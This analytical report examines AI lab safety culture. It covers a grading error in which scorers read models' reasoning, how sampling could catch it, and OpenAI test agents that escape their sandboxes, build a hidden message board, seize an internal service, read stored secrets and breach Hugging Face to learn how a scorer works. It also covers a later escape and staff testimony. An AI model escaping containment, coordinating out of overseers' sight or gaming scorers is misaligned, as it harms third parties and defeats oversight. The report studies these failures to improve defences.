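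These estimates are guesses by an outsider that hasn't seen the software. But even if the second is ten times too low, the work would take one engineer about five months, and the engineer's pay for that time would be a small part of the cost of training a frontier model. The criticism that Anthropic failed to learn from its first error is harder to judge, because it depends on when staff found that error and how much of Mythos Preview's training was left. Anthropic concedes much of the general point, saying that the errors it found while developing Mythos Preview reflect a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

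Redwood's easiest suggestion to carry out is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the scorers received. If a share *p* of episodes has a fault and a reviewer checks *n* episodes at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty episode is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The error in Mythos Preview affected 8% of episodes, so a reviewer checking 100 would have a 1 − 0.92^100, or about 99.98%, chance of finding it.

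| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger error, Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, if the figure covers all training | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Smaller error, Opus 4.6 | Below 0.01% | Below 1% | More than about 30,000 |

A person could do the first two checks in an afternoon or a few days. A program should do the third, because 30,000 checks at a minute each would take a person 500 hours.

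Redwood describes one way to automate this check: change the reasoning in a sample of attempts, leave everything else alone and see whether the score changes. Some of the changes would have to insert an admission of cheating, because a scorer that reacts only to such admissions would give the same score after a harmless rewording. Engineers could also add a unique code word to the reasoning and have a program raise an alarm whenever that word reached a scorer. The alarm would detect that the scorer had been shown the reasoning even if this didn't affect the score.

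The calculations assume that the reviewer picks episodes at random from the whole of training. A reviewer who took all 100 from ordinary coding tasks would have missed the larger error, which occurred elsewhere. A reviewer who knows where to look can do much better than random sampling. If one in ten requests for reports on misuse had the smaller error, checking 29 of those requests would have given a 95% chance of finding it. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to the end of training, where mistakes may have more influence on the finished model.

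The sums also hold only if the reviewer recognises the fault. A reviewer who recognised it only half the time would still have about a 98% chance of catching the larger error in 100 checks. But a reviewer who didn't know the rule could approve all eight or so faulty samples. Redwood attaches this condition to its own estimate, and says poor communication about the goal may have been part of Anthropic's problem. The reviewer therefore needs some familiarity with alignment, but one sentence of instruction would probably be enough.

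Redwood also warns against judging Anthropic's safety work in general by these cases. Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority, and Redwood thinks the company takes more care over the measures it does rely on. The April risk report supports the claim that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning. For example, when Anthropic considers whether Mythos Preview could copy itself to an outside server, it expects the model's reasoning to reveal such a plan but counts its monitoring of internal use as only a weak protection.

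The second part looks weaker than it did when Redwood wrote, because Anthropic has since disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons classifiers, which are hard to describe as a low priority. The two errors have a similar cause. Staff knew what was supposed to happen but had no routine way to confirm that it was happening everywhere.

### Knowledge needs a routine check

The staff's knowledge did have an effect, because without it neither lab would have had a rule against scoring the reasoning, and OpenAI would have had no reason to build a scan. A lab whose staff saw nothing wrong with scoring the reasoning might do it in every episode and would have no error to report. The lack of reports from other labs is therefore hard to interpret, because they may have avoided the error, missed it or never considered it an error.

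However, what alignment researchers know doesn't automatically reach the person who connects a scorer to a new office task. Once a lab has a clear rule like this one, a program that tests every task will probably prevent more errors than another round of staff training.

An automated scan detects only the faults it was written to detect. OpenAI's scan won't find test questions that have leaked into the training data unless an engineer extends it. Extending it to new faults still requires familiarity with alignment, and the errors that matter most in future may be ones it doesn't yet cover.

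Two labs are too few to show that OpenAI's process is better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's scan was more systematic than anything Anthropic has described for this fault, but OpenAI ran it after releasing the affected models. Neither lab has published how many faulty tasks of this kind it caught before training, when good habits would have had most of their effect. The labs also aren't independent examples, since their researchers read the same work on why reasoning should stay out of the score.

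The comparison suggests a modest and practical job for outsiders, which is to check random samples of scorer inputs. If the larger error affected Opus 4.6 at about the same rate as Mythos Preview, an assessor who knew the rule and received 100 random inputs would almost certainly have found it before Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card. The assessor would not have needed a long stay at Anthropic or a deep understanding of its systems. But the lab would have to let the assessor choose the samples, and some of them would contain training methods that it wants to keep from competitors.

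## Incident investigations: test agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the error with graded reasoning, this one harmed another company, which also investigated it. We can therefore compare parts of OpenAI's account with records that OpenAI didn't write.

OpenAI's technical report, released on 26 August, is the main source on what its staff knew. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research groups METR and Redwood Research and released the same day, describes what the investigators learned about the agents. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The account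 of what staff saw in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

### The warnings before the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. They got out by exploiting flaws in the shared internal service they used to install software packages.

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, during ordinary training. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed internet files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to break into the package service, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, which was also missing a file, left a note asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

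| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in the research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the package service, and staff find that agents have taken control of it | Leaders of the incident response, who don't know about the message board |
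| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents regain internet access and build a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an attack by unknown AI agents | OpenAI reads the announcement and asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI, and staff begin stopping the tests | Security staff |
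| 20–21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect the two cases, and OpenAI tells the public | The whole company |

Staff thus saw signs of the problem three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. One team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI doesn't name this team or say whom the team told.

Staff knew more about the second warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that responders had traced the June alert to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. The agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but the on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test. They may have reasoned that a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alerts, which would have been sensible if the agents had been attacking the practice targets in their sandboxes.

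By 5 July the agents had crashed the package service, which made the problem hard for staff to ignore. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws they had found and told JFrog, the company that makes the software. The response leaders didn't know about the message board, although the on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. They would presumably have learned of it if they had searched the previous month's alerts for the name of the service.

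This was a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in, and it wiped the message board as a side effect. But the model was the same one OpenAI had trained while the message board and internet access were available. A later review found that probing the surrounding systems had become more common during training, partly because it sometimes earned a reward. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Someone familiar with alignment would have been more likely to ask whether a model that had found one way out would look for another.

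OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. This is plausible and resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, where warnings stayed in one part of the organisation. But it explains the silence in May better than the decision in July. Any security team would treat the takeover of an internal system as an incident, and OpenAI's did. It is still unclear why the tests restarted two days later without closer monitoring.

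In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls the lack of extra monitoring "nothing short of negligence". Staff already knew by 5 July that agents were targeting the service, so his criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. He is an outsider, though, and outsiders rarely know what else a security team had to deal with that week.

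In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI concedes that staff made a mistake, not only that they had a chance to act.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face had much less information than OpenAI but identified the intrusion first. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the attack earlier that week. It uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, which took hours instead of the usual days.

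Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an openly available model on its own computers. It didn't yet know whose model had attacked it.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so as a worried customer, still unaware of its own role in the intrusion. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that role, though the alert concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to discover what the agents had done.

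Even after the alert came at 12:03, responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Perrow would call this a tightly coupled system, because the damage spread faster than people could intervene.

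OpenAI then learned, partly by luck, that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because an attacker had used them.

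OpenAI promptly disclosed the incident the next day, but its first account left out a lot. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the warnings in May and June. It described the agents' activity in May at a security conference on 5 August, and the missed warnings in its report three weeks later.

The first account was also misleading about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had broken in to get the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers before the attack. According to the agents' written reasoning, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that their answers would pass as legitimate. OpenAI later added that its own version of the scorer didn't contain the check the agents were trying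 to get past, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores. A lab that believed the first explanation might have concluded that hiding the answers better would be enough to prevent similar attacks.

### Safeguards that the tests lacked

OpenAI's commercial models run with several protections that were missing from these tests. OpenAI also monitored the chain of thought in other internal work but not here. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether each safeguard would have interfered with measuring the model's capabilities.

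| Safeguard | Where OpenAI used it | Would it have spoiled the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests | Products | Yes, because the model couldn't have attempted the tasks |
| Detailed standing instructions to stay within bounds | Products | Probably not, if they allowed attacks on the practice targets |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Some products | Perhaps, if it also blocked legitimate steps |
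| Monitoring of the model's chain of thought | Many training runs and most internal coding | No, because it only observes the model |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, since a lab needs to know what a model can do without them, but that reason doesn't apply to the monitoring. The main model in the incident ran with fewer restrictions than any customer's model and had some access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI may have thought the model needed less protection because it was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that the company never meant to release.

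After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. In early results, the software and standing instructions from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Even that reduction might not have prevented the incident. If 1 attempt in 100 ended in a break-out, OpenAI could expect about 100 break-outs in 10,000 attempts without the software and instructions, and about one with them. The chance of at least one would still be about 63%. Since the agents shared their discoveries, a single break-out could have been enough to cause the incident.

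OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, but OpenAI improved those monitors by studying this incident, so they ought to detect it. An extra day's warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and the breach still happened after the alert of 27 June gave them two weeks' warning.

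The test itself made trouble more likely. ExploitGym's creators had suspected that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained its prototype to be persistent and gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get.

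These factors were all known beforehand. As OpenAI notes, researchers have known for a decade that models find unintended ways to score well. Staff could have applied that knowledge to ExploitGym by giving agents a way to report that a task was impossible and stop. OpenAI now rewards its models for reporting impossible tasks and stopping.

### Escapes in other tests

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* also lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models had caused breaches.

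On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic's error was easier to prevent than OpenAI's because Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed to find unknown flaws to get out. Before each test, an engineer could have tried to load a public website from inside the sandbox and called off the test if the page loaded.

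Anthropic publicly disclosed the earliest of its tests roughly three months or more after they ran. It did so nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. If so, Anthropic's routine monitoring had missed the breaches, just as its routine checks had missed the disabled biological classifiers.

The Meta and Google cases happened during tests run by an outside contractor, Irregular. A lab that hands a test to a contractor also relies on that contractor to contain the model. Specialists in attacking computers may not be equally good at containing an agent that carries out such attacks.

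An incident also occurred during government testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, open internet access while testing it on a simulated computer network. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulation, one of which was reusing an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. AISI said a possible cause was that it hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

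These errors complicate the case for having outsiders run the tests. An independent assessor has less reason to hide a bad result, but each new place that runs a powerful model needs a secure sandbox, and a small evaluator may have fewer engineers to build one. Outside evaluators do have the same incentive as labs to contain the models, since a breakout would embarrass both.

OpenAI kept looking and found more past cases involving its own models. In September it disclosed that earlier in the year its models had disrupted the Australian government's web portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A few days later, according to Hindustan Times, it confirmed that models had also retrieved information from US government sites during training and testing, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The disruption in Australia was clearly harmful,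 but some of the US access may have been harmless because much of what these agencies publish is meant for everyone.

On 28 July, OpenAI said its review had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. The later discoveries don't necessarily contradict this, since none seems to have been as severe, but they show that a lab's first count of its incidents may be unreliable. OpenAI searched its own logs for about two months after the July incident before it told the public about the Australian case.

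### What the labs changed and paused

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype by 25 July and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, for two weeks according to Fortune (2026), and moved some of the researchers doing that work to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

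The permanent changes address most of the failures in the timeline:

- Risky code now has to run in more isolated virtual machines, with two separate barriers between them and the internet.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring is compulsory whenever OpenAI trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools.
- OpenAI tests the alignment of models that it uses only internally, as well as those it releases.
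- New rules say which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.
- The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, staff would instead have to show that it was safe to continue. NASA no longer routinely required this by the time of the Challenger launch. The rule also means that an on-call engineer would not have to persuade anyone that a vague worry justifies an expensive pause.

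Anthropic also paused some of its training (Kahn, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses were costly and voluntary, so they are good evidence that both labs took the incidents seriously. But they came after the harm. OpenAI didn't pause training when a team saw agents on the internet in May, or when agents took over an internal system in July.

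### The alarm that nobody followed up

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its repairs, another of its agents reached an outside system. The agent was in training and had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Hindustan Times reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France".

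The monitoring worked, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, puts the whole episode at two and a half hours.

OpenAI's August report had given the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of the most serious kind of alert, and an agent that reaches the internet from a closed sandbox seems to fit. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff took more than four times as long as it allowed. The reviewer may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, much as Challenger's managers wrongly trusted the backup O-ring.

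OpenAI had a safety case for this training, a reasoned argument that it was safe to run. India.com's *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company as saying the argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second was true, detection didn't help much because an alert has no effect unless a person or a program acts on it.

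This was a clear improvement on July. OpenAI recognised the problem within hours instead of days, and the agent asked a chatbot some trivial questions instead of breaking into 41 servers. But the harm was small partly because of what the agent happened to look for. An agent with the same access and a different task might have done much more harm in two hours.

The failure matters because a real escape tested the August repairs to isolation, monitoring and response within a month, and only the monitoring worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the repairs as insufficient. OpenAI was still putting some of them in place, so a few gaps are understandable. But it had already restarted its largest training run, so it presumably thought the repairs were good enough for that.

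Alignment training hadn't solved the problem either. OpenAI says the reward signal correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. A penalty makes behaviour less common over many attempts but can't rule it out in any single attempt, so the lab still needs a barrier and a stop button that work.

OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tried to break the system again. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and restart.

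Thin weekend staffing may help explain the slow responses. The alerts fell on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July, Sunday 19 July and Sunday 20 September. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, the chance that all four would fall on a weekend would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. However, anyone can find some odd pattern in four past events, and labs may leave more long tests running at weekends. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its own alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

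### One company's fault or every lab's problem

OpenAI says the risks extend beyond OpenAI and need the whole industry's attention. The company benefits from this view, because a problem that every lab shares is less embarrassing than one of its own, but independent evidence supports it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that labs can no longer guarantee agents will stay in their test environments, and cites researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

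The 44 incidents can't show whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals, because a raw count doesn't measure how often each lab fails. They also include faked results, which could occur without any weakness in a lab's sandboxes.

The argument that OpenAI has a particular problem depends mostly on how people responded. Staff saw agents on the internet and didn't stop them. They decided an alert didn't justify halting a test, and restarted the tests two days after discovering a takeover. In September a reviewer acknowledged an alarm, but the run continued. Jessica Hebenstreit, another security specialist whom IANS quotes, thinks the technical report makes OpenAI look worse because it reveals so many failures and missing controls.

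Her reaction shows why it is difficult to compare labs. We know about the decision of 27 June because OpenAI published it. No other lab has released a comparably detailed account of what its on-call staff saw and dismissed, so OpenAI may look different from its rivals partly because it disclosed more. OpenAI also doesn't say how many alerts its staff dealt with in those weeks, so we can't tell whether they dismissed one real alert among hundreds of false ones or one of only three alerts, which would be a different sort of failure.

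Each reading is probably right about a different part of the problem. Agents have escaped from tests run by several labs and by outside evaluators, so a better culture at OpenAI alone wouldn't have solved the containment problem. Slow detection also seems to be common, since Anthropic took months to report breaches from the spring. So far, only OpenAI has a record of staff seeing a warning and letting the work continue. That is a matter of culture, because stopping a test on 27 June required no new technology.

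OpenAI also responded more strongly when the problem did more visible harm. In May the agents' activity disrupted nothing and apparently led to no response. When it crashed a service that researchers needed, staff repaired the service. OpenAI paused training only after another company had suffered and the public was about to find out or already knew. This fits Kroll and colleagues' view that companies restrain themselves best when a failure quickly hurts them. The September pause is a partial exception, because OpenAI stopped valuable work over an escape that had done little harm, though reporters and politicians were watching the company closely by then.

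A lab could test its response to escapes by staging harmless ones at random times, including weekends, and measuring how long it takes to stop the run. Such a drill would probably have revealed the broken automatic stop before 20 September. An outside assessor could order and time the drills without seeing the lab's training methods, then publish each lab's response time in minutes. These times would allow a fairer comparison between OpenAI and its rivals than published incidents do.

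## Staff testimony and ratings of the companies' safety cultures

The decision to let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June looks like a failure of safety culture, but an incident report can't show whether it was typical of the company. People who have worked there can judge that better, although they have their own reasons for speaking or keeping quiet. Several outside groups also grade the labs, mostly from what the labs publish.

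### David Robinson's essay

The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

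OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson calls it trial and error. He says it "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow in scale as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

The first part is hard to dispute, because a lab can't learn from failures without having some. The second part matters more. Suppose each new generation of models brings ten new faults, and tests catch nine and miss one. If the harm one fault can do doubles with each generation, the missed fault in the fifth generation can do 16 times as much harm as the one in the first, even though the tests are just as good. To keep the harm constant, the lab would have to cut the share of faults it misses from 10% to about 0.6% by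 the fifth generation. Fixing each fault after it appears won't achieve that unless the lab also gets much better at finding new ones.

Robinson also writes that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Suppose he knew the careers of 300 colleagues. His chance of meeting no one with this background would be about 5% if 1% of OpenAI's staff had it (0.99^300), and about 74% if 0.1% did. OpenAI may therefore employ a few such people, but probably not many. Zvi Mowshowitz, who published long extracts from the essay on his blog, says that to his knowledge Anthropic and Google don't hire such people either.

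Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it in place before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his concern that a model may recognise an alignment test, behave well to get a good score and then act differently in real use.

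The two proposals would help with different errors. A safety engineer from a power station might well have asked how Anthropic knew that its biological weapons classifiers were running, or who at OpenAI could stop a test on a Saturday. The same engineer might have seen nothing wrong with a scorer that read a model's reasoning. Experts also need the authority to stop things, which the Thiokol engineers lacked before the Challenger launch. The demand for new science is much harder to meet because nobody knows how long the research would take. Robinson told The Ezra Klein Show that the problem in alignment is that "we don't know how" to do it, rather than a lack of effort or resources.

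He criticises a shared optimism about solving problems as they come up, not careless individuals. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". His view is similar to Vaughan's account of NASA, in which sincere and competent people approved the launch.

### Replies to Robinson

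OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

This is partly true. OpenAI has paused training twice since July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that it also cancelled the release of a model it had found to be unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. The cancellation is evidence against Robinson's view, because OpenAI acted on its own tests instead of releasing the model to customers. But both training pauses came after agents had reached outside systems, which is the pattern he describes. OpenAI also didn't address his point about missing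 expertise in its statement.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, did address Robinson's criticism. He called its core, that AI hasn't adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, "substantial and correct". He said that practices that worked a year earlier, for the models of 2025, can no longer prevent serious incidents. He also described Robinson as sober and thoughtful, without fixed opinions about whether AI will destroy humanity. An employee has little to gain from publicly agreeing with someone who has just condemned his employer, so Achiam's response is better evidence than the official reply.

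Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, arguing that if the technology has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how the company learned this. Brundage accepts that some lessons can come only from real use, and he then narrowed his complaint to cases where a company releases a product with flaws it already knows about and learns nothing extra from the release.

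Brundage's distinction helps in judging past errors. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but its testers had said something was off, and the company might have learned as much from a few more days of testing as it did from the release. Anthropic's quality faults in August 2025 are a better example of unavoidable learning, because one of the bugs appeared only under particular conditions.

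Mowshowitz thinks Robinson is right about OpenAI but doesn't ask for enough. He says the safety practices of nuclear plants and airports would suit today's models but be inadequate for systems much smarter than people. He also rejects Robinson's suggestion that the need is new, since a company has to prepare before the danger arrives.

Mowshowitz rates Anthropic's culture above OpenAI's. He says Anthropic works hard on its culture and that its technical staff show more understanding and responsibility than people at other labs. However, he has also met Anthropic employees who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their rivals. Anthropic's record gives them little reason for that confidence, since the company left a safeguard switched off for eleven months.

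His comparison depends on conversations with people at Anthropic and OpenAI who were willing to talk to a well-known critic of the industry. They probably care more about safety than their colleagues do. This could make both companies' safety cultures look better than they are without changing which ranks higher, unless one company's staff feel freer to talk to him.

### Policies for raising concerns

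Staff who see a problem need a way to report it inside the company. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a few months after insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such disclosures. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a whistleblowing policy.

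Transformer describes OpenAI's policy as general and short on specific protections. Most OpenAI staff can be fired without notice and lose valuable future payouts as a result. Reports also go through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. An engineer with a vague worry about a test might therefore reasonably decide to say nothing.

The policies explain how to report a concern more clearly than what happens next. The Future of Life Institute says the published policies include anonymous channels and some protection against retaliation, but even the leading companies score at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants companies to publish how often staff use these channels and how each case ended. A higher number of reports could mean either more problems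 or more trust in the channels.

The Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba hadn't treated whistleblowers in line with their written policies. They criticized Meta most, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for published policies.

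### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, including in work with an external organisation that evaluates AI models.

The fired researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to preserve the ability to monitor AI. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired all three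 for putting safety before its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejected this on 9 October, in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* reports the BBC's understanding that safety concerns weren't the reason for the firings, but names no source, so this may just repeat OpenAI's account.

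Some evidence favours OpenAI. All three researchers had posted about AI safety for weeks without losing their jobs. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. A lab also has to control who shares its internal information, or its security rules have little effect. But OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the further breach, and a company could tolerate criticism on social media yet punish staff for giving information to an investigator. Someone independent would have to read the investigation's file to settle the matter.

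Whichever side is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking openly, as the three researchers said they feared. If colleagues can't tell which conversation with METR broke the rules, their safest choice is to tell METR less. Staff reported slightly fewer incidents at English hospitals that they thought punished people, though the correlation was weak. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors who will work inside the company. These assessors will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk to them, so OpenAI should give staff a clear written rule on what they may share.

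### Who leaves, who stays and who talks

Robinson is one of many critics who have left. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the whole industry, including OpenAI, where he had also worked.

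Unhappy employees are more likely to leave and, once they have left, to speak out, so public testimony overrepresents them. At a hypothetical lab, 10% of dissatisfied staff leave each year and half of those speak publicly, while only 2% of satisfied staff leave and 5% of those speak. A dissatisfied employee there is 50 times as likely as a satisfied one to leave and speak publicly in a given year.

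| | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff who think the safety culture is poor | 200 | 600 |
| Public critics per year | 10 | 30 |
| Public defenders per year, on average | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share of leavers' public testimony that is critical | 93% | 99% |

Three times as many staff criticize the culture at lab D as at the other lab, but nearly all the public statements by people who left either lab are critical. The tone of the testimony is therefore almost useless for comparing the two. The number of critics relative to the size of the workforce is more informative, but only if staff at both labs are equally free to speak. A lab with strict non-disparagement agreements may have few public critics however bad its culture is.

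People who stay have the opposite bias. They may be more satisfied, hold shares in the company, or fear losing their jobs. Their praise is weak evidence, but their criticism deserves more attention because they may take a risk by voicing it. Achiam's agreement with Robinson is one example. Tech Brew (2026) mentions another, an Anthropic researcher who told the New Yorker that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop". Some doubters stay because they think a careful person does more good inside a lab than outside it, so a lab can keep many worried employees without solving the problems that worry them.

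Robinson's testimony is stronger than most because OpenAI could easily disprove his claim about hiring from its own records if it were false, and a colleague who stayed agrees with the core of his criticism. He also helped design the process he criticises, so he is harder to dismiss as an outsider. But his job was to write about safety for the public, so he may have known less about how engineers built sandboxes or handled alerts at night.

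A confidential survey of everyone at a lab would avoid most of the selection bias in staff testimony. An outside body would have to run it and keep individual answers from the company.

### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It records a score, the relevant quotations and the reasons for each company and criterion, so others can check the judgements.

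Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

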